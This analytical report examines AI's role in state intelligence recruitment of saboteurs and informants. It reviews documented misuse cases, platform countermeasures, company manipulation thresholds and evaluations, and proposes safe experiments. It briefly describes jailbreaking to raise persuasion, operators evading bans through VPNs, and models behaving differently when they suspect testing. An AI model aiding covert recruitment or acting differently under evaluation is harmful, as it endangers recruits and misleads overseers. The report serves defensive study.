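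A small error rate matters much more when software handles many recruits. Suppose it makes a mistake serious enough to cause an international crisis in one task out of 1,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

Human handlers also make serious mistakes, such as the 2024 parcel plot, which came close to starting a fire on a cargo plane. But each human handler runs only a limited number of recruits, whereas many copies of one model could make the same mistake at once. Luna's attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan did little harm to a shop, but an AI handler that confused two countries could order an attack in one that its government wanted to leave alone.

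Software could handle trivial tasks and refer serious ones to an officer for approval, but it would need information about the larger plan to tell them apart. Most tasks are trivial, so approvals would take up little of the officer's time. However, a task's seriousness often depends on its purpose. Filming an apartment building looks minor unless somebody intends to kill a person who lives there. A service may not want to trust the software with details of the plan.

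Approving the handler's requests also does not control what the recruit does. Dylan Earl's handlers reportedly cut his fee for not waiting for their final confirmation, but the London warehouse had already burned.

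## Documented uses of AI in recruitment, and what limits them

As of early December 2026, no public case shows a language model recruiting a saboteur from first contact to completed task. Most known cases of AI in state recruitment involve people hired to provide information or research. The operators used AI to translate, write and generate images, and ran the operations themselves.

### Paid offers to officials and experts

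In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly during office hours in mainland China. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes how they posed as staff of three firms, one of them a consultancy supposedly based in Turkey. They used ChatGPT to translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, as well as offers to pay for classified documents. Some of their messages were public replies to journalists and researchers. Others appeared to be private, and OpenAI did not have enough evidence to judge whether they worked.

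The evidence that an intelligence service was behind the network is fairly good but incomplete. The users described the three firms as fronts for collecting intelligence, but OpenAI did not name a government or agency. Some of the users' text read like marketing for influence operations, so they may have been contractors trying to impress a client. They were not very careful, and left Chinese characters in the menu of the consultancy's English website even though ChatGPT gave them fluent English.

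OpenAI described a similar group in February 2026. The group, probably in China, posed as a Hong Kong consultancy and had ChatGPT draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. One user gave the model screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile to personalise the email. Users also asked which American states had the most federal officials. This is a cruder way to look for candidates than using the AI agents that can identify people from anonymised profiles. OpenAI could not tell whether the group sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

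In early June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was recruiting through job sites. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how officers posing as consultants or human resources staff advertise for analysts and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. The officers then ask for a trial report, and later offer more money for information that is not public. The advisory does not mention AI, and none of the steps it describes requires AI.

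The following week the FBI announced that it had seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) cites an FBI affidavit that says the sites relied on false or stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. The Justice Department accused Chinese intelligence of using AI-generated content to "trick, recruit, or coerce" people with security clearances. But AI-generated photographs serve the same purpose as stock photos and do not automate a recruiter's work.

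No trial has tested the affidavit's allegations. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes 13 websites linked to alleged Chinese intelligence-gathering effort* reports that the people behind the sites denied that any foreign government was involved. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) calls the Americans they approached "unwitting", though anyone who sold sensitive information to an unknown client would have had good reason to wonder who the client was.

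Chinese recruiters did not need AI to approach people on a large scale. According to Padovan, in *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West*, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese-linked accounts had approached around 20,000 people in the UK through LinkedIn and similar sites. China denied this. People probably wrote most of those messages, since ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. AI may have made such messages easier to produce or more convincing since then, but no public figures compare the two periods.

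### Employees who did not know their employer

A Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" employed people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that its operators used an invented identity, Mia Clark, to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that the employees "conducted research tasks in good faith".

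If OpenAI is right, these researchers were closer to fully unwitting than almost any known saboteur. They did not know the sponsor, and their tasks gave them little reason to suspect a hidden purpose. They could be kept unaware because the work was ordinary research, with a salary and a plausible employer, and a recruiter who wants a warehouse burned cannot offer a job like that.

AI played a small part in the operation. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. In some of the reports, the operators took credit for events they had not caused, so the reports are weak evidence of what the operation achieved unless other evidence confirms them.

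OpenAI is confident that the operators were in Russia, but less sure who employed them. The evidence suggests links to Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over some of Prigozhin's influence work after his death. According to leaked documents that Lautman describes, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now controls Politology. A separate investigation found that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

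The same operators said they had persuaded people to act without hiring them. Posing as education officials in Lima, they emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that at least one school did so. A school event is legal and schools are used to following official instructions, so the operators did not have to pay, threaten or befriend anyone. Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of a harsher version of this trick, in which recruiters pose as police.

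OpenAI's report also covers an Iranian operation that seems to have gained more from AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. The editors accepted the articles based on what they read, which is some evidence that AI made the operation more effective. However, publishing an article is routine for an editor. OpenAI also could not identify who ran the operation, which looked like a commercial campaign for hire.

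### Iran's recruitment bot

The most automated recruitment on the public record may not use a language model. FDD's *VIPs This Way Please* (2026) describes a Telegram bot that collects details from people who want to work for Iranian intelligence and vets them before a human handler contacts them. The bot saves the handlers time and helps keep their own accounts hidden. A scripted bot can collect details and vet people with a list of questions, much as Privet Bot did with menus.

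FDD attributes the bot to Iran's intelligence ministry. The channels that advertised it openly claimed to be Iranian intelligence, which anyone could do, but a channel belonging to Handala, a hacker persona linked to the ministry, also promoted it. The operators used generative AI to make advertising videos aimed at Israeli officials with access to secrets and at people "from all walks of life". Of the cases here, this one has the closest connection to sabotage, because Iran also pays Israelis for arson and other attacks.

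The bot's two main channels had about 5,000 and 2,500 followers, many of them possibly fake. FDD does not say how many people answered the bot's questions or went on to work for a handler, so the bot's contribution to recruitment is unknown.

### How far automation has gone

In the table, the level of automation refers to conversation with the person the operators wanted to use.

| Case | Stage | What software did | Level of automation | Attribution |
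|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGue Focus, 2025 | First contact and offer | Translated messages | Writing aid | Users described their firms as intelligence fronts; no agency named |
| Hong Kong consultancy, 2026 | Spotting and first contact | Looked up general information and drafted emails | AI drafting | Probably China; no agency named |
| Seized websites, 2026 | First contact | Made photographs | None known | FBI allegation against Chinese intelligence |
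| Dark Clark, 2026 | Handling | Mostly wrote internal reports; also translated and edited | Writing aid at most | Operators in Russia; employer uncertain |
| Iranian bot, 2026 | Advertising and assessment | Made videos; collected and vetted applications | Automated questions, then a person | Iran's intelligence ministry, according to FDD |

No language model in these cases is known to have held a conversation with a recruit without a person approving the messages. The Chinese dating-app studio and the Cambodian scam group both automated more of their conversations because they made their money from large numbers of people. An intelligence service that wants a few well-placed officials can write to each one by hand.

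Microsoft has reached a similar conclusion about hackers. Its security researchers say that most malicious use of AI still consists of producing text, code or media, while people choose the targets and decide when to act. They have seen early experiments with AI agents but no large-scale use, which they attribute to poor reliability and operational risk. Reliability is improving, so this assessment could soon be out of date. One North Korean group has already used AI agents to prepare attacks, including building fake company websites.

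Microsoft also describes North Koreans who get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. They use AI to write applications, answer colleagues and keep a consistent tone across email and chat. Here the recruit deceives the employer rather than the other way round, but this is still good evidence that AI can help a person maintain a false identity at work for a long time. The North Koreans still have to appear in video interviews and do the job.

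### Why the absence of a case is weak evidence

Most public information about how operators use AI models comes from AI companies, and each company can see only how its own models are used. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues ran AI models on their own computers. OpenAI learned of this only because the user had also asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. Dark Clark was discovered in much the same way. If a service kept both its conversations and its paperwork on its own machines, AI companies would have no record of either.

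Police may find every message the recruiter sent on a recruit's phone, but usually nothing that shows who or what wrote them. Investigators also have little reason to find out, because the charge against an arsonist does not depend on whether he was chatting with a person or a program. Cases tend to become public late, so if an intelligence service began using AI recruiters this autumn, the first evidence might not appear until 2027 or later.

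A calculation with invented numbers shows what the silence can and cannot rule out. Suppose each recruitment run by AI has a 5 percent chance of becoming public as an AI case. If there had been 20 of them, the chance of hearing about none would be:

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent

If there had been 100 cases, the chance that none became public would fall to about 0.6 percent. The lack of a public case would therefore be good evidence against widespread use but poor evidence against a small trial. The calculation is still too optimistic, because it assumes that each case has an independent chance of discovery. If investigators have no way to recognise an AI recruiter, they could miss all 100.

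Undercover reporters from OCCRP and Vot Tak provide some independent evidence. The recruiters they chatted with seem to have been people, but reporters have published only a handful of such chats, and the recruiters they caught were among the least careful.

### Refusals and account bans

Companies that run models on their own servers can train them to refuse harmful requests and can ban users who make such requests. Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. His later reports suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They already had hundreds of staff and other models.

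Requests connected with recruitment often look innocent. OpenAI acknowledges that the emails from the supposed Hong Kong consultancy sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment. A real consultancy might ask for the same text, so refusing such requests would also block honest businesses. The VAGue Focus users' requests to translate offers to buy classified documents were more obviously suspicious, and a model could reasonably refuse them. But a recruiter can avoid using the model for the incriminating part of a conversation.

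Account bans are based on a user's whole history, so they can catch a pattern that no single request reveals. But they come after the fact. The Dark Clark operators hired staff and published dozens of articles before OpenAI banned them. Although OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, the operators had gained access through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A banned user can also try to open another account.

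Monitoring may be more useful than the bans. The operators told ChatGPT what they were doing, whom they were pretending to be and what they wanted their bosses to believe, which gave investigators a fuller account than most human assistants would have. Linvill told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". This benefit will last only while operators use hosted models carelessly, and each published report gives them a reason to stop.

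### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, found that eight models complied with between 5.75 and 80 percent of requests for misinformation. The highest rate was for an open-weight model stripped of its safety training.

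With open models, the loss of monitoring probably matters more to a recruiter than the loss of refusals, because no model would refuse most of a recruiter's small talk. Open models also do not need to match the best hosted ones, as the British persuasion experiments showed with a small open model.

Running a model privately takes computers and some technical skill. These requirements would deter a man like Jan Pol more than a state intelligence service, which would soon meet them. Controls on hosted models are therefore most useful against small groups, contractors and careless employees. Messages from any model still have to reach the recruit, usually through a third party's app.

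### Removing accounts and websites

Messaging apps can delete a recruiter's account whether a person or an AI writes the messages, but the main weakness of this measure is delay. The Iranian recruitment operation first appeared in August 2024 on Telegram, TikTok and the dark web, and according to FDD, the platforms removed its accounts only months after they were detected. The operation later returned with almost the same bot name, with a "2" added at the end. The new channels opened in late March 2026 and were gone by 9 June, so they lasted at most about eleven weeks.

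That was faster than the first removal but still slow, since handlers sometimes began murder plots within days of recruiting someone. The fake consulting firms lasted much longer. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that the campaign allegedly began in November 2023, about two and a half years before the FBI seized the sites, and that the FBI believes there are others.

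AI can help a recruiter start again quickly by producing a new website, staff photographs and advertisements, but it cannot replace an audience as easily. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular. Blocking a large, established channel such as Grey Zone should therefore hurt a recruiter much more than deleting a throwaway account.

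### Detecting coordinated accounts

Software can find groups of accounts that work together, which would help platforms act sooner. For *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*, Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025) collected more than 17 million messages from 13 Telegram channels. They found two networks of accounts, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian, that replied to ordinary users with propaganda. In some channels, the larger network wrote around 5 percent of all messages. The researchers' software recognised a propaganda account from a single message 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for human moderators.

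Similar software might work well on job advertisements like Jan Pol's, because computers can easily spot near-identical posts. But Kireev and colleagues explain that Telegram leaves most of this moderation to the owner of each channel or group, so the owner of a chat for Ukrainian warehouse workers in Poland would have to install the software himself. He may have no time to do so, and no reason to if recruiters are paying him to advertise.

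The method's bigger weakness is that it relies on public messages. Once a candidate writes to the recruiter, the rest of the recruitment happens in a private chat that channel moderators cannot read. The data also come from 2023, and the accounts in them repeatedly reused the same long texts. A language model can write a new text each time, so the method might be less accurate today.

### Chatbots that talk to recruiters

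Defenders can also use language models to talk to suspects. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, built DarkBot, which poses as an ordinary member of hacker forums and asks questions. In simulations based on 100 real discussions, DarkBot was given only the opening post of each and recovered about 73 percent of the hacking techniques mentioned in the original discussions.

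The researchers then tested DarkBot on real forums by having it join one discussion in each of 20 similar pairs. Over a week, the discussions it joined produced an average of 3.85 more useful details than the others. In a wider trial of 104 live conversations, no forum banned it and nobody openly accused it of being a bot. Its conversations revealed data breaches that were still in progress.

The same approach could help police learn what recruiters are offering, which accounts they use and where they want attacks. The forum trial is only modest evidence that it would work. DarkBot posted 213 messages in 104 conversations, or about two in each, whereas a recruiter may question a candidate for days and ask for identity documents. Hackers on a forum also often enjoy explaining their work to strangers, but a recruiter wants the candidate to carry out tasks that a chatbot cannot do, such as filming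 a railway line. When the first task arrived, officers would have to supply fake evidence that it had been done or take over from the chatbot.

Chatbots posing as candidates could also waste recruiters' time. A few dozen persistent ones would have taken up much of Jan Pol's day. An automated recruiter would lose far less, since it can hold extra conversations for very little money. The tactic would become weaker as recruiters automated, although fake candidates could still corrupt any data an AI recruiter was using to learn who says yes.

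### Public warnings

Governments try to warn potential recruits before recruiters contact them. Besides the Five Eyes advisory, American, Australian and British agencies have published guidance for people who receive suspicious job offers, and Ukraine's SSU has a chatbot for reporting Russian recruitment attempts. No public study appears to measure how many people have turned down an offer because of a warning.

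The FBI's seizures provide indirect evidence that alert members of the public help. Dan Wierzbicki, an FBI counterintelligence official, told the Associated Press that much of the information came from people who "came forward that something didn't seem right". They may have seen an official warning or become suspicious on their own, so the case does not show that warnings work. It also does not show how many others were approached and kept quiet.

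AI is making some of the usual advice on spotting fake recruiters less useful. The Canadian version of the advisory lists spelling mistakes, poor grammar and profile pictures that turn up in an image search as warning signs, but a language model can correct the errors and an AI-generated portrait has no original to find. AI does not make suspicious payments look more legitimate, however. The people who went to the FBI had noticed that they were receiving cryptocurrency or unusual online payments for supposedly normal consulting. The advisory also warns of money from accounts with no clear connection to the company.

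A warning is most useful to someone who would refuse if he understood the offer, such as a courier who thinks he is delivering cushions. It is less useful to someone who has read a price list for arson and wants the money, because he already knows the job is a crime. He may not know that recruiters often fail to pay or that the police catch many of the people they hire, so a campaign that told him this might do more good than one that taught him to recognise a foreign spy.

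## How to measure what AI adds to recruitment

Too few cases are public to show how much AI helps recruiters, so much of the evidence will have to come from experiments. AI companies already run experiments on manipulation, but these focus mostly on propaganda and election interference. None of the thresholds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published specifically concerns recruiting saboteurs.

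### What the companies track

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it and labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the threshold concerns uplift.

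One burned van would probably not count as severe harm, though attacks by hundreds of arsonists might. The April version also added lower "tracked" levels for less extreme dangers. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that might undermine human control. They do not cover manipulation.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The original version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion among four tracked categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion.

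OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but defines capability tiers only for the other risks it covers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring did expose the Dark Clark operation, but it reveals a capability only after someone has used it.

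Anthropic also treats manipulation mainly as a matter of legal compliance. A footnote in its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes highly persuasive AI as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include, and the July 2026 version still has no threshold for it. A separate framework, published in December 2025 to comply with California's law, now has two tiers for harmful manipulation.

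In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Of the companies' thresholds, Tier 2 comes closest to describing an automated recruiter, although it covers only the conversation, not the payments or the tasks.

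### The tests that exist

When OpenAI still tracked persuasion, it used a test called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and another plays a target with an imaginary $100. The test measures how often the con artist gets a payment and how much of the money it extracts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57 percent of conversations, largely by asking for only two or three dollars. The test resembles the recruitment stage, except that a saboteur expects the recruiter to pay him.

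*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. The model talks to a simulated person about subjects that range from harmless opinions to plainly harmful acts, and another model judges whether each message attempts persuasion. Kowal and colleagues found that many leading models were often willing to argue for harmful positions, and that jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) could make them more willing.

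Anthropic's more elaborate test for its manipulation tiers has the model run a propaganda campaign lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social networks, where it can open accounts, post and track its results. The software bans some accounts and limits others, which tests whether the model adapts. In one scenario the model tries to discourage voters, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. It attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. The score, out of 32, is the median of the eight attempts at the hardest level.

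Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 in September 2026, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to separate strong models from stronger ones, and because the "people" in the test were copies of Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, places that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

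When Google introduced its manipulation threshold, a representative told Axios that its new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on policy, investment and health measured both what a model tried to do and whether the attempt worked (Google DeepMind, 2026).

| Test | Target | What it measures | Closest stage |
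|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's influence campaign | Simulated users | Ability | Spotting, through public posts |
| The romance-baiting experiment | People | Ability | Development |
| MakeMePay | Another model | Ability | Recruitment |
| APE | Another model | Willingness | Recruitment |
| Google DeepMind's experiments | People | Both | Recruitment |

None of these tests covers assessment or handling. The best evidence on handling comes from businesses run by AI agents, such as Luna's shop, which had no comparison group.

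### Willingness and ability

Whether a model refuses a harmful request doesn't show how well it could carry out the task, so companies measure ability with a "helpful-only" version, which has had less safety training and seldom refuses. Anthropic's scores of 29.5 and 28.5 come from such a version. The fully trained model refused to take part in either scenario.

The refusal is reassuring about that product, but the scenarios were obviously against the rules. Mythos 5.1 refused a lower share, about 86 percent, of 112 malicious tasks on a simulated computer. Some of those tasks involved surveillance or collecting data without permission. A recruiter's requests often look more innocent than either set. A test of whether a model will help a recruiter should include requests that are harmless individually and worrying only in combination. It should also include similar requests from honest employers,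 so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everyone who wants to hire a courier.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's general audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might refuse more often because it thinks it is being graded, or go along with a scam because it believes the victim is imaginary.

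### A harmless test for each stage

A fuller evaluation would give each stage of the recruitment cycle its own harmless test with human volunteers. Researchers would assign the work at random to four kinds of recruiter:

- a person with ordinary search and translation tools but no generative AI
- a person with the same tools and a language model
- a language model working alone
- a scripted bot

Uplift is the difference in results between people who recruit with a model's help and people who recruit without it. Comparing a model working alone with an unaided person shows whether software could replace the recruiter. A bot that sends fixed messages is also a necessary comparison, because some recruiters already use scripted menus. If that bot, offering a decent fee, recruits as well as the model, the model's ability to converse adds nothing.

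Researchers should record working hours as well as success rates, because a less persuasive model can still recruit more people per hour of human work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided recruiter talks to 100 candidates a week and persuades 8 percent of them, or eight people. A model might persuade only 4 percent, but if the same recruiter can supervise 1,000 of its conversations in a week, the result is 40 recruits, five times as many.

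| Stage | Harmless task | Scripted bot's method | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Find volunteers who have a rare, harmless trait | Keyword search | Share of choices that are right, share of people found, and cost |
| Assessment | Judge who is honest and who will keep an appointment | Fixed questionnaire | Separate error rates for honest people and impostors |
| Development | Text volunteers for several weeks | Stock messages on a timetable | How much of a real bonus they entrust to their partner |
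| Recruitment | Ask volunteers to run an odd but safe errand | One message with the task and fee | Share who do it |
| Handling | Direct, check and pay for a chain of errands | Fixed rules for accepting proof | Chains completed, payment errors and staff interventions |

To test spotting, volunteers would let researchers search their public posts for a trait, such as singing in a choir, and would fill in a questionnaire that shows who has it. The trait has to be about as rare in the test group as the one a real recruiter wants, or the software would look better than it is. Two other problems are harder to fix. Volunteers probably post more than average, and a model's training data may already include information about some of them. A fifth group that only advertises for singers and waits for replies would also be worth adding, since most recruiters of saboteurs do something similar.

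To test how well a recruiter assesses candidates, researchers could give some volunteers a false background and pay them extra if they fool the recruiter. Every volunteer would also make an appointment for a few days later. Attendance would be a better test of reliability than a personality questionnaire because it records what people did. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, since a judge who calls everyone a liar catches every impostor but also wrongly accuses every honest volunteer. The stakes would still be much lower than for a real undercover officer, and impostors would probably make up a larger share of the volunteers than of real candidates.

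The development test could build on the romance-baiting experiment and remove some of its weaknesses. Volunteers would not have to spend a minimum time on each chat, and anyone who stopped replying would count as a failure for the recruiter. Every recruiter would make the same request at the end. For example, each volunteer might receive £10 and decide how much to pass to their chat partner. The researchers would triple that amount, and the partner would choose how much to give back. Economists use games of this kind to measure trust, and this one would show whether the volunteer expects a stranger to return money. Researchers should pay the human recruiters by results, because a comparison with bored staff would exaggerate any model's ability.

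The errand in the recruitment test should be strange enough to make volunteers wonder about it. They might carry an empty sealed box from one university building to another, or count the red bicycles outside a library at a certain time. Researchers would offer every group the same fee, count only completed errands as successes, and record who asked what the errand was for and who went ahead after a vague answer. This is probably as close as a harmless experiment can get to the unwitting courier, but it would reveal very little about arson. Volunteers may also assume that nothing in a university study can be dangerous, which would raise compliance in all groups and could hide differences between them.

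To test handling, each recruiter would direct perhaps five errands per volunteer over several weeks, while the researchers secretly paid some volunteers to submit fake proof. Rejecting honest work would count as an error, as would paying for a fake. The main danger is that staff will help the software without reporting it. A researcher helped GPT-4 when it hired its TaskRabbit worker, though openly. Researchers should set rules in advance for when a person may step in, and report every intervention in the results. They also need to use the same version of the model throughout, since companies update their products often.

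### How many volunteers the tests need

Small experiments cannot measure rare behaviour. Suppose 5 percent of volunteers run the errand for an unaided person, and researchers want to know whether AI doubles that to 10 percent. By convention, they might ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. They might also use a two-sided 5 percent test, which finds a difference in either direction and gives a false alarm one time in 20 when none exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

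*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where the two numbers come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent test and the 80 percent power. With rates of 5 and 10 percent:

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² = 432

A slightly more exact formula gives 435 people per group. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, it takes about 2,300 per group. The rate doubles in both cases, but the rarer behaviour needs more than five times as many people. A study with four groups would need about 1,740 people in the first case and more than 9,000 in the second.

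Long conversations make the experiment expensive. If human recruiters spent 15 minutes a day for a week on each volunteer, a group of 435 would take about 760 hours. A group of 2,300 would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. The design has two groups with human recruiters, which doubles these hours. Researchers could save money by choosing an easier errand, since detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent acceptance takes only about 290 people per group. But an errand that so many people accept is even less like sabotage.

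Several complications increase the numbers. If researchers compare the model's group with each of the other three and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 percent, they need a stricter test and about 580 people per group instead of 435. Human recruiters also differ in skill, so volunteers who talk to the same one are not fully independent. Suppose ten people share 435 volunteers, about 44 each, and the correlation between volunteers with the same recruiter is only 0.02. The sample then contains about as much information as 235 independent people:

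435 / (1 + 42.5 × 0.02) = 235

Even if none of 435 volunteers accepted a request, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent. At that rate, a recruiter who made the same request to 100,000 similar people could expect about 700 to accept.

### Why the stage scores cannot be multiplied

If the five tests are run separately, their results can't be multiplied like the rates in the recruitment funnel. Each of those rates applies only to people who have passed the earlier stages, whereas separate tests would use fresh volunteers each time.

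Suppose 10 percent of people are eager and 90 percent are reluctant. At each of two stages, 80 percent of the eager people continue and 10 percent of the reluctant ones do. A test with fresh volunteers would find that 17 percent pass either stage, and multiplying gives:

0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9 percent

But if the same people go through both stages, the eager ones make up almost half of those who reach the later one. The share who pass both is:

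0.10 × 0.80² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 7.3 percent

Multiplying would have understated the result by a factor of 2.5. It can also overstate the result, for example when a friendly model keeps talking to many people who would never do the errand. Multiplying the uplifts is worse, because a model that doubled the success rate in each of five tests would appear to produce 32 times as many recruits, even if most of the gains came from the same few willing people.

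To fix this, researchers could follow one group of people through the whole process. They would assign everyone to a type of recruiter at the start, then calculate what share finished the chain of errands, keeping even first-day dropouts in the total. The trial would need to be large because few people would reach the end. Researchers could still use the separate tests to find out where AI helps and where it fails, and to decide whether the large trial is worth running.

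### Simulated volunteers

Simulated people cost little, are available by the thousand and cannot be harmed. They work well for testing whether a model is willing to attempt recruitment, since a refusal counts the same whether the person is real or simulated. They can also show whether a new version of a model behaves differently, or which of 50 set-ups is worth testing with real people.

Simulated conversations are much weaker evidence of ability. A simulated courier doesn't actually drive to Vilnius or mention the odd request to his wife. If the same company trained both models, the recruiter's style may also be unusually persuasive to the target. Anthropic makes a similar point about Tier 2, which depends partly on whether a real person comes to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts.

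Researchers could check the simulations by testing the same AI systems on real and simulated people and comparing the two rankings. The comparison would mean little with only a handful of systems, but with 20, a correlation above about 0.44 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A high correlation would support using simulations to rank systems, but it would not show that a system with a 57 percent success rate against another model would have the same rate against people. Researchers would need to repeat the check whenever the models changed substantially.

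### Consent and risk

Telling volunteers exactly what an experiment measures would spoil it, but researchers can tell them in advance that some partners may be software, that some information about partners may be false, and that a full explanation will come at the end. Volunteers then consent to deception in general without knowing the details. They will probably be more suspicious than people on Telegram, so the results would tend to understate how well the deception works.

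Deciding whom to exclude is harder. An ethics board would probably keep out children, people in acute distress and perhaps people with serious debts. Recruiters look for some of these people, so excluding them makes the study safer but the sample less representative. Researchers should accept that loss. They could include adults with modest money worries if the fees were too small to pressure anyone, but they should not look for the most vulnerable person a model can exploit.

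Volunteers should be able to leave without losing their basic pay, and someone outside the research team should read the chats and have the power to stop the trial. The debriefing matters more after several weeks of conversation than after ten minutes, because a volunteer may have lost what felt like a friend. A person should deliver it promptly and let volunteers withdraw their data. The human recruiters also need support, since their job in the experiment is to win people's trust under false pretences.

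Strange errands can also frighten bystanders. A sealed box left in a corridor may prompt someone to call the police, so all errands should take place on property the researchers control, with the security staff informed. Researchers should not make fake offers of money to commit arson to see who accepts. Anyone who accepted would have to live with having agreed to it, and the offer might make crime seem more normal or lead someone to act on their own.

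### What to publish

Researchers can publish a study's design, number of participants, planned outcomes, success rates, the uncertainty around those rates, and any failures, so that others can judge the result. They should keep private the material that would help recruiters more than the public, including the instructions given to the model, the false identities, the full chats and any model trained during the tests. They should also withhold any breakdown of which kinds of people complied most often, because recruiters could use it to choose targets.

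Withholding this material makes it harder to catch mistakes. An independent laboratory or a government institute could hold the full data, repeat the analysis and publish whether the results match. Researchers should also register the main outcome beforehand, because a study with five stages and four groups produces many numbers from which they could pick a striking one.

### What investigators could collect

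Experiments can show what AI is able to do, but not whether intelligence services use it. Police and security services could learn more about that from the phones they already seize, if they recorded the same basic facts in every case:

- the time from first contact to first task and to first payment
- the number of messages and how quickly the recruiter replied
- any change of account or apparent change of writer
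- whether the recruit asked about the sponsor or the purpose, and what answer he got
- what the recruiter promised, what he paid and whether the task was done
- whether the same wording turns up in other cases

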